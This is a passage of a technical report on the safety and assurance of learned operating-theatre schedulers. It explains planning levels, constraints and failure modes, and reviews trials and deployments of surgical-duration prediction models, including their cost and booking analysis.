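# Safety and Assurance of Learned Schedulers for Operating Theatres and Hospital Staff

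## How operating lists are planned and how a learned planner can fail

An operating list is the set of operations planned for one operating theatre on one day, in order, with start times. People usually draw it up, often on a digital planning board that shows which rooms and staff are free. A learned scheduler is a planning system that does some of this work with a model trained on data. The model either predicts a quantity the plan depends on, such as the length of an operation, or makes the plan itself. It may be a simple statistical model or a large language model. The risk to patients is indirect. A list that staff cannot carry out leads to cancelled operations, longer waits and theatre teams working into the evening, and it can leave an emergency patient without a room.

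### From blocks of theatre time to changes on the day

*Taxonomic classification of planning decisions in health care* (Hulshof, Kortbeek and colleagues, 2012) sorts hospital planning decisions into a hierarchy in which each decision limits the ones below it. Strategic decisions, at the top, set how many theatres and staff a hospital has. Planning within that capacity happens at three lower levels.

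At the tactical level, hospitals divide theatre time into blocks, each consisting of one theatre for a half or full day. A repeating timetable, the master surgical schedule, assigns each block to a specialty or a surgeon. *Operating theatre efficiency* (NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation, 2024), a guide for hospitals in New South Wales, describes a cycle that commonly spans four weeks, in which surgeons often keep their time because they held it before. Other hospitals treat all theatre time as a shared pool, or open a block to other surgeons when it looks likely to be partly unused. *A two-phase heuristic approach to multi-day surgical case scheduling* (Vancroonenburg, Smet and Vanden Berghe, 2015) notes that fixed blocks simplify later planning but leave less room to fit operations in than a shared pool does.

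Offline (advance) operational planning turns the blocks into lists. Planners choose patients from the waiting list and give each a day, a theatre, a place in the order and a start time. Under England's "6-4-2 model", surgical staff agree their leave six weeks ahead and their lists four weeks ahead, then recheck the plans at two weeks, according to Public Finance's *‘Thousands more operations could be done with improved NHS efficiency’*.

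Online operational planning takes place on the day of surgery, when an operation overruns, an emergency patient arrives or a nurse calls in sick. Smid (2024), in *Development of a Decision Support System for Operating Room Schedule Management*, studied it at a Dutch university hospital, where a coordinator oversees the running schedule and relies largely on experience. The staff Smid interviewed repeatedly described the conversations with colleagues behind each change to the schedule. Smid concluded that a support system for this job will always need human input.

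Some papers divide planning into different levels. *Integrated Framework for Long-term Elective Surgery Management under Uncertainty* (da Silva, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026), for instance, has a strategic, a tactical and a single operational level.

A good planner at one level cannot make up for a bad decision at the level above. In *Operating-Room scheduling under uncertainty*, Sadegh Zadeh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied seven months of records from an Australian hospital with 12 theatres. The hospital cancelled many emergency operations for lack of a theatre, while blocks for elective operations (those planned in advance) stood partly empty on the same weekdays. Its block timetable kept the two kinds of patient in separate theatres. A model that only orders the day's elective list cannot change that timetable.

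### What an operation needs at once

An operation can start only when a suitable theatre, a surgeon, an anaesthetist, nurses and the right equipment are all available at the same time. Afterwards, the patient needs a bed in the recovery area and, in some cases, one in intensive care. *Evaluating Bio-Inspired Metaheuristics for Dynamic Surgical Scheduling* uses a blocking rule, under which a patient cannot leave the theatre until a recovery bed is free. A full recovery area therefore stops the next operation even if everything else it needs is available. Sadegh Zadeh and colleagues cite a study in which a lack of recovery beds accounted for 15% of cancelled operations. Hospitals also cancel operations because of missing equipment, late starts, overruns and teams without the right mix of skills, according to NHS England's improvement guide *theatres surgery and perioperative care*.

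Some requirements are easy to miss because they follow from others. In the UK a mobile X-ray machine needs a trained radiographer to work it, as *Intra-operative fluoroscopic radiation exposure in orthopaedic trauma theatre* explains, so a hospital with one radiographer on duty cannot run two machines at once. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation points out that two operations that share a set of instruments may need an operation that uses other instruments between them, to give staff time to clean and sterilise the set.

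Some resources are needed for only part of an operation. A supervising surgeon, for example, may attend only the crucial part. *Robotic Intraoperative Imaging in Orthopaedic and Trauma Surgery* reports that, over the first 300 operations with one mobile X-ray machine, the machine was in use for an average of 35.2% of the procedure, though the figure was 69.6% for operations on the upper end of the thigh bone. Reserving the machine for whole operations therefore leaves it idle for much of the time. To reserve it for less, a planner has to forecast when it will be needed, which may be for several short periods rather than one continuous one.

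### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a limit that a plan may never break, while a soft constraint is a preference that it may break for a stated penalty. Vancroonenburg and colleagues, who developed their planning method with a software company, wrote out both kinds in full. Under their hard constraints, each operation gets at most one day and one theatre, operations in the same theatre can't overlap, and every operation must fall within opening hours. Each required person or machine must be present for the part of the operation that needs it, and can serve only one operation at a time. The order within a theatre must also follow set priorities, such as putting patients with latex allergies before the others and patients who may be infectious last. The soft constraints include using preferred theatres, scheduling operations so that a student surgeon can attend, putting colleagues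 who work well together on the same operation and avoiding moves of bulky equipment.

An infeasible plan is one that breaks at least one hard constraint, and a scheduler's feasibility rate is the share of its plans that break none. A scheduler could reach 100% by leaving patients off its lists, because an empty list breaks no hard constraint of this kind. Vancroonenburg and colleagues recognised the same problem with soft constraints, so their program first minimises the total length of unscheduled operations, ahead of every preference.

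Researchers partly choose which limits to treat as hard. Some of the models that Sadegh Zadeh and colleagues review treat a theatre's capacity as strict, while others let a plan exceed it but penalise overtime, the time that a theatre or its staff work beyond the planned end of the day. Vancroonenburg and colleagues never plan past closing time and let the hospital decide whether the leftover operations justify staying late. Because of these choices, the same feasibility rate can mean different things in different studies.

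A plan is feasible on paper if it obeys every hard constraint when each operation takes its planned time, and feasible on the day if it still obeys them all under the real durations, emergencies and absences. Plans that are feasible on paper often fail on the day because operation times vary so much. Suppose that each planned time is the median, so that an operation overruns half the time, and that overruns are independent. At least one operation on a list of four will then overrun on 15 days out of 16. Longer planned times would make overruns less frequent, but da Silva and colleagues note that scheduling too few operations in a block leaves scarce theatre time unused, while scheduling too many leads to overtime and cancellations.

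### One X-ray machine, two theatres

A small example shows how a delay spreads. Two theatres, rooms 1 and 2, share one X-ray machine. Room 1 needs it from 8:00 to 10:00, and room 2 needs it from 10:00 to 12:00 for patient A. Room 2 then has patients B and C, who each need two hours in theatre but no X-rays. Room 2's nurses finish at 16:00. Planned times include cleaning, and moving the machine takes no time. The plan is feasible on paper because the two X-ray bookings don't overlap.

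On the day, the operation in room 1 lasts until 10:30. The machine cannot be in both rooms, so patient A waits.

| Room 2 | Planned | Room 1 overruns, same order | Room 1 overruns, A and B swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A (X-ray) | 10:00–12:00 | 10:30–12:30 | 12:00–14:00 |
| Patient B | 12:00–14:00 | 12:30–14:30 | 10:00–12:00 |
| Patient C | 14:00–16:00 | 14:30–16:30 | 14:00–16:00 |
| Nurses' overtime | none | 30 minutes | none |

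Patient C's operation starts half an hour late, even though it does not involve room 1 or the X-ray machine. If the end of the nurses' shift is a soft constraint, the hospital pays for 30 minutes of overtime. If it is a hard constraint and no other nurses can take over, the coordinator cannot start the two-hour operation at 14:30, and patient C goes home untreated. The swap in the last column avoids all this, but only if patient B and B's surgeon are ready by 10:00, no ordering rule puts A first, and somebody notices the overrun before patient A is under anaesthetic.

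Spare time in the list also reduces overtime. If room 2 has gaps totalling *g* minutes after patient A, an overrun of *d* minutes in room 1 causes max(0, *d* − *g*) minutes of overtime. With a 20-minute gap and a 30-minute overrun, the nurses would stay 10 minutes late.

The same formula explains why a planned time can be right on average and still cause delays. Suppose the operation in room 1 is equally likely to finish 30 minutes early or 30 minutes late. Patient A is not due until 10:00, so an early finish does not help room 2, but a late finish delays it by 30 minutes. The average error in room 1 is therefore zero, while the average delay in room 2, without gaps, is 15 minutes.

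If room 1's planned time instead ran from 8:00 to 10:30 and room 2's list stayed the same, the machine would be booked twice between 10:00 and 10:30, and the plan would be infeasible before the day starts. The conflict covers the same half hour as before, but a program could find this one the previous evening by comparing the booked times. It would have found no conflict in the original plan, because those booked times did not overlap.

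Hospitals do run short of X-ray machines. After the double earthquake in Türkiye, staff at one trauma centre had to queue patients by urgency, and the queue eased when three more machines arrived (*Aftermath Türkiye’s double earthquake*).

### Where learning enters, and what can go wrong there

A planning system can use learning in four places. Where it is used largely determines whether to expect a plan with visible errors or one that looks sound but fails on the day of surgery.

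The simplest use of a learned model is prediction, where the model estimates a number and a person or an ordinary planning program uses it. *Artificial Intelligence in Operating Room Management* (Bellini, Russo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 22 studies in which models estimated quantities such as the length of an operation, the time a patient spends in recovery or the risk of a cancellation. The typical failure is a plan that is feasible only on paper because an estimate was wrong, like the two hours allowed for room 1. *Prediction accuracy versus rescheduling flexibility in elective surgery management* (Smet, Doneda and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem with hospital beds. In its model, the planner uses predicted lengths of stay to pick next week's patients on a Friday. The actual lengths of stay become known only after surgery, and when patients stay longer than predicted, the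 ward may have no bed for the next arrival. A second planning step each weekday then repairs the schedule, for example by postponing admissions or moving patients between wards.

A planning program can also magnify prediction errors. When more patients are waiting than can be operated on that day, the program tends to choose operations that seem to fit, especially those whose length the model underestimates. The errors on a finished list may therefore be larger than the model's average error. The data behind the predictions are also a weak point. Smid found that the hospital's records of operation lengths were unstandardised and often incomplete, which made it harder to estimate the length of individual procedures. Of the 17 studies on operation times that Bellini and colleagues list, only one had external validation, meaning a test on data from outside the setting where the model was built.

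Learning can instead guide a solver, a program that searches for the best plan within stated limits. The number of possible plans is enormous, and a trained model can steer the search towards promising ones. *A Reinforcement-learning-based Column Generation Algorithm for Integrated Operating Room Planning and Scheduling* (2026) is an example of this approach. Column generation builds a plan from a small pool of candidate pieces, such as one theatre's list for one day, and keeps adding pieces that could improve the result. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and numerical reward. Poor guidance makes the search slower or the plan worse, with more idle time or fewer patients treated. If the solver still enforces every stated limit itself, poor guidance should not produce a plan that breaks one.

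A solver enforces only the limits stated to it. If nobody has entered the X-ray machine as a shared resource, the solver may book it in both theatres at 8:00 and return the plan as optimal. This problem is older than learned schedulers, and a learned guide inside the solver does not fix it. Vancroonenburg and colleagues cite a survey of hospitals in Flanders in which 26% had scheduling software but found its plans impractical, because the plans might contain errors or leave out resources. Only 11% had software whose plans they could use.

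A third use of learning is a trained policy, a model that takes the current state of the theatres as input and returns the next action, such as moving a patient to another room. Developers typically train it in a simulator that scores each simulated day. The policy can choose a forbidden action unless another program removes that option. If the score penalises overtime too lightly, the policy will keep nurses late. On a day unlike any in the simulator, such as one with two theatres out of use, the policy can make choices that nobody has tested. Hand-written rules fail in similar ways. *A Digital Twin Based Decision Support System* (2025) re-ran one day of surgery with several simple rules for placing urgent patients, and the "first fit" rule put a patient in a theatre that had been closed for hours. Presumably the rule checked whether the room was empty but not whether it was staffed.

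Finally, a language model can write the schedule itself, as text, from a description of the patients, rooms and limits. This lets a hospital state a new rule in a sentence instead of in code. But the same request can produce different plans on different occasions, and generating text includes no guaranteed check that time slots do not overlap. A plan can be infeasible because it books a machine twice, leaves out a patient or uses a theatre that the hospital does not have. Stronger models make fewer of these errors, but the method does not rule them out, so some developers add a validator, a separate program that checks the finished plan against the written hard constraints.

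Systems can combine these uses, which changes where failures occur. For example, a language model might translate a ward manager's instructions into constraints for a solver. The solver would then satisfy every constraint it received, including any that the language model had mistranslated.

### Four questions to ask of a scheduler

A product's name is a poor guide to what it learns. *Development and clinical application of an Intelligent Operating Room Scheduling System* describes software that assigns theatres using daily capacity limits, flags for special operations and a fixed weekly table of surgeons and departments. It applies no machine learning to past schedules. The first question is therefore whether a system learns a duration, a way to search, a choice of action, the whole plan or nothing.

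The limits may be enforced by a solver, a validator, a restriction on the actions a policy can take, a person, or nothing.

The evidence for a system may come from tests on invented patients, from a replay (a run of its plans against durations and arrivals from past hospital records), or from real use. It also matters whether developers tested the system at a hospital other than the one that supplied the training data, and whether they counted the patients left off the list as well as the constraints broken.

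Finally, it matters who reviews the plan before it affects a patient, and when. A planner who reads the lists the evening before can catch an X-ray machine double-booked for 10:00. Only someone watching the theatres at 9:45 can see the overrun in room 1, and that person needs the authority to change the order in room 2.

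## Predicting how long operations take: a randomized trial and a hospital-wide deployment

Researchers have built many models that predict how long an operation will take, but few have tested what happens when a hospital uses one. *Machine learning models to predict surgical case duration* (Spence, Shah and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 studies that compared models with the usual methods, either the surgeon's own estimate or the average length of past operations. Seven studies found a statistically significant gain in accuracy, and only one of the 14 was a randomized trial.

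### A trial at a cancer centre

*Effect of a predictive model on planned surgical duration accuracy* (Strömblad, Baxter-King and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial, which included 683 patients who had colorectal or gynaecological surgery at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York between April and June 2018. The researchers randomized patients within 29 groups, one for each combination of surgeon and campus, so that a fast surgeon's patients would not end up mostly in one arm. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, using up to 300 variables about the patient, the procedure, the surgeon and the hospital.

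A copy of the trial's registry entry (Syfrah, 2018) describes how each arm worked. In the control arm, the scheduling office checked whether the default length for an operation was far too short or too long, then kept it, took a figure from the surgeon's notes or made its own estimate. In the other arm, the model ran at 3 am on the day before surgery, and between 7 and 10 am a scheduling manager replaced the existing length with the model's prediction. Each operation already had a room and a start time by then, so the trial tested better lengths on lists that people had already drawn up. It did not test whether predictions help staff choose which patients go on a list, which Abbas (2025) studied for hip and knee replacements. It also left out emergencies and other operations added within the last 24 hours, which often disrupt lists.

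| Mean, in minutes | Usual estimate | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error in the planned length | 59.3 | 49.5 |
| Delay to the next operation's start, colorectal | 70.2 | 7.8 |
| Delay to the next operation's start, gynaecological | 36.9 | 20.2 |
| Delay to the next operation's start, all | 49.4 | 16.3 |
| Time the patient spent in the facility before surgery | 173.3 | 148.1 |
| Time between one operation and the next | 70.6 | 69.1 |

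Accuracy improved by a modest 9.8 minutes (P = 0.03), and the average error was still large, at almost 50 minutes. Patients' waiting time fell by much more, from 49.4 to 16.3 minutes. That is possible because the absolute error counts early and late finishes alike, but only late ones delay the next patient. According to Physician's Weekly's *Machine Learning Tool May Streamline OR Scheduling*, Strömblad and colleagues found that the model reduced the usual tendency to book too little time.

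Part of the fall in delay may come from how delay is measured, which is the difference between the planned and the actual start. If the model books a longer first operation, the second patient's planned start moves later, and the recorded delay shrinks even if that patient enters the theatre at the same time as before. The time patients spent in the facility before surgery also fell, by 25.2 minutes. This measure does not depend on the plan, so it is stronger evidence that patients waited less.

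The trial's outcomes did not include overtime, cancellations or the number of operations completed. In a commentary quoted by Physician's Weekly, the surgeon Alik Farber pointed out that the trial also did not report patients' ratings of their experience. The registry entry lists prediction error as the only outcome, so the waiting-time results call for slightly more caution than the accuracy result.

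### When patients in both arms share a list

Randomizing individual patients is a problem in an operating theatre because the time staff book for one patient affects how long the next one waits. Statisticians call it interference when one participant's treatment changes another's outcome.

Suppose a theatre has three operations in a row, each taking 120 minutes, with no cleaning time between them. The usual method books 100 minutes for each operation, and the model books 120. The waits depend on whether the usual method or the model set the booked times for the first two operations.

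| First operation booked by | Second operation booked by | Second patient's wait | Third patient's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | Usual method | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Usual method | Model | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Model | Usual method | 0 | 20 minutes |
| Model | Model | 0 | 0 |

A hospital deciding whether to adopt the model needs to compare the top row with the bottom row, where the average waits are 30 minutes and zero. A trial that randomizes patients produces all four rows equally often. If the researchers group the waits by each patient's own arm, they find no difference, because a patient's booked length affects only the people who come later. If they group them by the arm of the preceding operation, the average wait is 25 minutes after the usual method and 5 minutes after the model. This 20-minute difference is closer to the true benefit of 30 minutes but still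 understates it by a third. For example, the third patient in the second row waits 20 minutes after an operation that the model booked perfectly, because the first operation had already run late.

Strömblad and colleagues measured the delay of the "following" operation, which suggests that they grouped delays by the trial arm of the preceding operation. If so, their result may understate the effect of using the model for every patient. Lists with patients from both arms would also hide part of the harm from a model that booked too little time. Some outcomes, such as overtime, can't be attributed to one arm when a list includes patients from both.

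Randomizing whole days removes most of this, since everyone on a day's list then has the same method. *A statistical model-driven surgical case scheduling system improves multiple measures* (Kougias, Tiwari and colleagues, 2019) had already done so, allocating 207 operating days at one centre either to a regression model that accounted for the patient and the operation, or to the average length over the previous four years. The main outcome was the error in predicting when the day would end, which is a much closer measure of overtime than the error for a single operation. The end-of-day error averaged 7.2 minutes with the model and 30.8 with the historical average. Staff scheduled 379 operations under the model and 356 under the average. They also scored worse on a standard burnout questionnaire in the weeks that used the historical average, both for detachment from patients and for sense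 of accomplishment.

In the same trial, the rate of serious events within 30 days, including deaths, heart attacks and infections, was similar in each arm (2.2% with the model and 3.2% without, P = 0.44). With so few events, a trial of this size could miss a real difference in either direction.

Because the trial randomized whole days, its 735 operations provided only 207 independent units, so chance differences between days matter more. Days can also affect each other, for example when staff postpone a patient from Monday to Tuesday. Hospitals could reduce this effect by randomizing whole weeks, but they would then have even fewer units.

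### Duke's model, from booking to daily use

A prediction made the day before surgery is too late to help decide how many operations fit on a list, and Spence and colleagues noted that hospitals need predictions weeks ahead. In *Development, deployment, and implementation of a machine learning surgical case length prediction* (2023), Zaribafzadeh, Webster and colleagues built a model at Duke University Health System in North Carolina that uses only what the hospital knows when a surgeon's office requests the operation, which may be months before surgery. They trained it on 80,595 elective operations from 2021 and tested it on 27,303 from January to April 2022, across 20 surgical services and 12 locations.

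The surgeon's identity is one of the most useful facts about an operation's length, but it is awkward to feed into a model. The first version had a separate yes-or-no column for each of 643 doctors, and it had no column for anyone who joined later. Zaribafzadeh and colleagues replaced these columns with what they call a similarity cascade. For each new operation, the program looks for past operations that match on four things:

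1. The surgeon, the main procedure code, the number of procedure codes and the range of "work value", a standard American measure of how much work a procedure takes.
2. If there is no match, the same features without the surgeon.
3. If there is still none, the main code and the number of codes.
4. Finally, the main code alone.

The program finds the first level that has a match and passes the median and standard deviation of the lengths there to the model. If no level has a match, it passes a blank. The model is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The version with the cascade was as accurate as the one with 643 columns (57.8% of operations within 20% of their actual length, against 57%) and trained about five times faster. It no longer fails when a surgeon is new, although it bases predictions for that surgeon's patients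 on how long colleagues take.

The researchers also adjusted the loss function, the formula that scores errors during training. They started from the squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual lengths, which penalizes underestimates more than overestimates of the same number of minutes. For a 60-minute operation, a prediction of 30 minutes is penalized nearly three times as much as a prediction of 90. The resulting model overestimated short operations (30 minutes or less) 2.6 times as often as it underestimated them. Short operations are numerous, so booking too much time for them would have reduced the number of patients the hospital could treat. The researchers therefore added two adjustable parameters, one for short operations and one for longer ones, and searched for values that kept the overall error low while balancing overestimates and underestimates. The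 final version overestimated 20.7% of operations by more than the 20% margin and underestimated 20.6%. Duke had required such a balance before it would use the model. Its human schedulers had underestimated 2.6 times as often as they overestimated.

On the day after a request, one program extracts the data by 4 am, and a second makes them available by 5 am. The model runs at 6 am, and by 7 am its prediction appears in a field of the electronic record that schedulers use for booking. The steps are an hour apart to allow for delays. Zaribafzadeh and colleagues registered the system with Duke's internal committee for clinical algorithms, then ran it from May to July 2022 in what they call silent evaluation.

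Some schedulers started using the predictions during the silent-running months, so that period is a poor baseline for judging what came afterwards. On 1 August Duke told its schedulers to use the model, though they could still change its estimates. By the end of the year, the typical gap between their bookings and the model's predictions had narrowed by 7 minutes.

The results for the 33,815 operations from August to December can be used to compare schedulers with and without the model, and to compare the model against the schedulers it was helping.

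| Change in the share of operations, in percentage points | Schedulers with the model, compared with schedulers in January–April | Model alone, compared with schedulers with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20% of the actual length | +3.4 | +5.9 |
| Underestimated | −4.3 | −11.2 |
| Overestimated | +1 | +5.3 |

Schedulers became more accurate, but on average they would have done better by accepting every prediction. The gap was wider for short operations, at 18.8 points. Some of their changes may still have been right, since a scheduler may know that a trainee will be operating, and the averages do not separate well-informed changes from habitual ones. The comparison over time is the weaker of the two because Duke had asked surgeons' offices to enter procedure codes more carefully as part of the same project. Zaribafzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have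 come from that.

The most widely reported figure from this study is a saving of about $79,000 in overtime over four months. It comes from the test on past records, before the model was in use. For operations that ended after normal hours, Zaribafzadeh and colleagues calculated 538 fewer overtime hours with the model's predicted lengths than with the schedulers'. They then assumed two members of staff per operation and an overtime rate of $73 an hour, which gives $78,548. This is an estimate, not a measured reduction in payroll. A more accurate forecast does not shorten an operation, so the hospital saves money only if somebody uses the forecast to move an operation or arrange staff differently. Both the paper and Medical Xpress' *Algorithm improves accuracy of scheduling surgeries* (2023) say that the model "could potentially" reduce overtime costs by this amount.

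In live use, the same calculation gave a difference of only 31 hours over five months, worth about $4,500 on the same assumptions. Schedulers were already using the model's predictions by then, so the 31 hours are only the further time they could have saved by following it completely. After August, theatre use fell by only 0.36% in the day-surgery theatres and 0.18% in the inpatient ones, during a severe shortage of nurses. The researchers take this as a sign that the model helped to keep the schedule steady. It may have, but there was no comparison group without the model.

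### What a wrong booking costs

The $79,000 depends heavily on the price of a theatre minute, and published prices vary widely. *Effects of increased body mass index on one year outcomes*, a study of shoulder surgery, uses an average of $62 and cites a range of $22 to $133. *Current State of Surgical Lighting* collects other American estimates, including $25.55 for children's appendix operations, about $37 across California hospitals, and $60 to $100 in New York. For the UK, *A health economic analysis of the management of open lower limb fractures* uses £18.98, a Scottish figure from 2011 that is probably too low.

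Some of the spread is real, but much of it depends on what each figure includes. *Economic impact of enhanced recovery after surgery protocol* counts €25 a minute in fixed costs for a heart surgery theatre and adds staff separately, at only €1.75. At the high end, *Observed rates of surgical instrument errors point to visualization tasks* reports that one American hospital charges $107.71 to $177 a minute, which includes a markup over its costs.

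An average cost per minute is usually the wrong number for judging a schedule, because most of it covers expenses that are the same whether the theatre is busy or empty. Duke's assumption of two people at $73 an hour comes to $2.43 a minute. At $62 a minute, the same 538 hours would be worth about $2 million, roughly 25 times as much. The larger figure makes sense only if the hospital can use the saved time for more operations. Zaribafzadeh and colleagues cite one such estimate, in which saving 9.6 minutes on each of 10,904 operations a year was worth $3.7 million. But 9.6 minutes at the end of a list is too short for another patient, so the savings are useful only when several fall in the same theatre on the same day.

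The cost of a cancellation is harder to estimate. If nobody can fill a cancelled two-hour slot, the hospital loses about $4,500 worth of theatre time at the California average. The patient may have fasted, taken time off work and arranged care at home for nothing, and still needs the operation. Better predictions of how long operations take would prevent only some cancellations. *Surgical Scheduling via Optimization and Machine Learning with Long-Tailed Data* (2022) describes a heart surgery service in which 84% of cancellations fell on the 40% of days when its intensive care unit had 23 or more patients. Cancellations were about eight times as frequent on those days as on others. To prevent those cancellations, a planner has to forecast how long patients will stay in intensive care, which an estimate of theatre time does not provide.

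Overruns also do harm that a hospital leaves out when it prices them at the overtime rate. *Development of Predictive Model of Surgical Case Durations Using Machine Learning Approach* (2025) lists longer fasting for patients, staff fatigue and a higher risk of medical errors. Overruns may also drive nurses away by making their hours unpredictable. *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model* (Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla, 2008) cites research that links stable schedules to nurses' job satisfaction and unstable ones to turnover.

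### The best length to book

Once a hospital has put a price on a minute of overrun and a minute of idle time, it can work out how long to book. Olivares and colleagues treat this as a newsvendor problem, after the newspaper seller who must decide how many copies to buy before knowing how many people will want one. Let *D* be the operation's actual length, which nobody knows in advance, and *q* the booked length. If a minute's overrun costs c_over and an idle minute costs c_idle, the average cost of booking *q* minutes is

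c_over × E[max(0, *D* − *q*)] + c_idle × E[max(0, *q* − *D*)],

where E stands for the average over all the lengths the operation might have.

Now consider booking one more minute. Let F(*q*) be the probability that the operation finishes within *q* minutes. With probability 1 − F(*q*) the operation would still be running, and the extra minute saves c_over. With probability F(*q*) it would already be over, and the extra minute costs c_idle. It is worth adding minutes as long as the expected saving, c_over × (1 − F(*q*)), exceeds the expected cost, c_idle × F(*q*). The best booking is where the two are equal:

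F(*q*) = c_over / (c_over + c_idle).

The best length to book is therefore a quantile, the length within which a given share of such operations finish. If overruns cost $60 a minute and idle time costs $20, that share is 60/(60 + 20), so the hospital should book the 75th percentile. Suppose also that the median length is 120 minutes and that lengths are lognormal, so their logarithms follow a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 75th percentile of a bell curve lies 0.674 standard deviations above the middle, so the best booking is 120 × e^(0.3 × 0.674), or about 147 minutes.

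| Booked length | Average overrun | Average idle time | Average cost | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes (median) | 17.6 minutes | 12.0 minutes | about $1,290 | 29.6 minutes |
| 147 minutes (75th percentile) | 7.7 minutes | 29.1 minutes | about $1,040 | 36.8 minutes |

The longer booking costs about a fifth less, but its average absolute error is 7 minutes larger. Absolute error was the main measure in the Memorial Sloan Kettering trial and is common in other research. A hospital that picks its model by that measure will tend to get one that predicts the median duration, which is the best booking only if overruns and idle time cost the same. Duke's requirement that overestimates and underestimates be equally common has much the same effect. Treating the two costs as equal may be sensible for a busy day-surgery unit, but a hospital that chooses its model in either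 way makes that assumption even if nobody states it.

Developers can build the costs into training. If the loss function adds a penalty of 60 for every minute of underestimate and 20 for every minute of overestimate, the model learns to predict the 75th percentile instead of the median. Alternatively, the model can predict the whole distribution and the hospital can choose the percentile afterwards, which lets it change its costs without retraining.

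Either way, the model has to estimate how uncertain each operation's length is. With a spread of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the best booking in the example rises from 147 to 168 minutes, although the median is still 120. In *Predicting Surgery Duration with Neural Heteroscedastic Regression*, Ng, Gabriel and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to predict both the length of each operation and its uncertainty. Using records from a large American health system, they found that the uncertainty differed between operations, and estimated that their method would reduce overbooked minutes by about 20% compared with existing practice. *Quantile regression forests for individualized surgery scheduling* also passes each operation's predicted distribution to a program that sets the start times, and tests this numerically on data from Memorial Sloan Kettering.

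One way to set the two costs is to infer them from planners' existing bookings, as Olivares and colleagues did with 258 heart operations at one hospital. The bookings made sense only if an idle minute cost 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as a minute of overrun, which corresponds to booking between the 36th and 39th percentile. Earlier research had suggested that overruns cost more than idle time, because overtime hours cost more than regular ones. Olivares and colleagues offer two explanations unrelated to the hospital's true costs. Surgeons may be overconfident, since operations with several procedures overran 75% of the time and simpler ones about 60%. They may also give short estimates on purpose, to fit their patients into their allotted time. A hospital that took its costs from past bookings would build any such overconfidence or deliberate underestimation into its new system.

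The rule suits that heart service unusually well because its surgeons rarely did two operations in a day. On a longer list, one operation's early finish can make up for another's overrun. Adding 27 minutes to each of four operations would set aside 108 minutes, which is likely to be too much. Some planning methods therefore set one buffer for the whole day instead.

### What duration models from 2025 and 2026 add

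Recent models are more accurate than the averages built into hospital software, though most of the evidence still comes from past records. In *Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model*, Rosenthal, Perron and colleagues (2026) used 55,495 operations at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. They trained on data from 2022 and 2023 and tested on the first four months of 2024. This is a fairer test than a random split because a model in use has to predict future operations from past ones. They used separate models for the time before the procedure, the procedure itself and the time from its end until the patient leaves the room.

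The model's average absolute error was 39.6 minutes, compared with 51.8 for the estimate built into the electronic record. Much of the gain came from avoiding large errors. The model underestimated 9.7% of operations by more than an hour, compared with 13.8% for the built-in estimate. Out of 8,728 operations, the number predicted to within 30 minutes rose by only 213. Rosenthal and colleagues did not compare the model with human schedulers, who often correct the built-in estimate, and the hospital had not yet put the model into use. Like the Memorial Sloan Kettering model, it relies on information available up to the day before surgery.

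Its most useful result is for operations with little or no history. About 22% of the Pennsylvania operations had too few past matches for an average, so staff's rough times for each procedure replaced it. The model predicted the length of 35% of these operations to within 30 minutes, compared with 29% for the built-in estimate, and cut underestimates of more than an hour from 37% to 23%. It was still wrong by more than half an hour for nearly two in three. According to Periop Leader (2026), the anaesthesiologists Franklin Dexter, Brenda Fahy and Richard Epstein argue that methods combining data with the surgeon's or scheduler's estimate often do well for uncommon procedures. That would be a good reason to let people override a model for rare operations, even at a hospital like Duke, where overriding it made bookings less accurate overall.

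Language models are also used in this work, mainly to interpret text. *The Role of Machine Learning in Management of Operating Room* (2025) includes a study of 201 wrist-fracture repairs in which a language model turned radiology reports into inputs for a prediction model. The share of operations within 15% of their predicted length rose from 26.8% to 58.9%, although 201 patients is a small sample. In 2026, *Predicting Pediatric Urological Surgery Duration Through Multimodal Patient-Physician Feature Fusion* described using Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to sort surgeons' free-text plans into 23 categories. The researchers ran it inside the hospital's own network to keep patient data there. Sorting the plans addresses the inconsistent records that make lengths hard to estimate, but it can also introduce errors that are not visible in the schedule. For example, if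 the language model puts a long operation in a category of short ones, the predicted length will be too low.

Forecasts of theatre time leave out the gaps between operations, which averaged about 70 minutes in the Memorial Sloan Kettering trial. HospiMedica's *AI Tool Predicts Surgical Scheduling Gaps to Improve OR Utilization* describes a June 2026 study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst that modelled the time between the end of one operation and the start of the same surgeon's next. Across nearly 86,500 operations at Baystate Medical Center, gaps were longer around emergencies, heart and chest surgery, and operations that were especially demanding for the surgeon, and shorter in eye surgery and orthopaedics. A planner who allows the same gap after every operation will therefore tend to run late in heart surgery and leave theatres idle in eye surgery, even if the operation lengths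 are predicted accurately.

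## Testing a planner on past records: hip and knee replacement lists

The models at Memorial Sloan Kettering and Duke predicted durations more accurately for lists that people drew up. A hospital can also let a program build the lists from the predictions, which researchers call predict-then-optimise. In the notation of *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026), a model *f* turns what the hospital knows about its patients, *s*, into predicted durations, ξ̂ = *f*(*s*). A solver then finds the plan *x* with the lowest cost *c*(*x*, ξ̂), treating the predictions as exact. Researchers usually estimate the plan's real cost by replaying it with durations from past records.

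### Half a million joint replacements

Lex, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Predict-Then-Optimize Elective Orthopedic Surgery Scheduling*, tested this approach on elective hip and knee replacements. Their data came from an American College of Surgeons database covering more than 700 North American hospitals, with 302,490 knee and 196,942 hip replacements from 2014 to 2019. They trained one neural network for knee replacements and another for hip replacements on records from 2014 to 2017, tuned them on 2018 and tested them on 2019. The networks used 33 facts about each patient. The database has no details about surgeons, so the networks could not account for differences in surgeons' speed.

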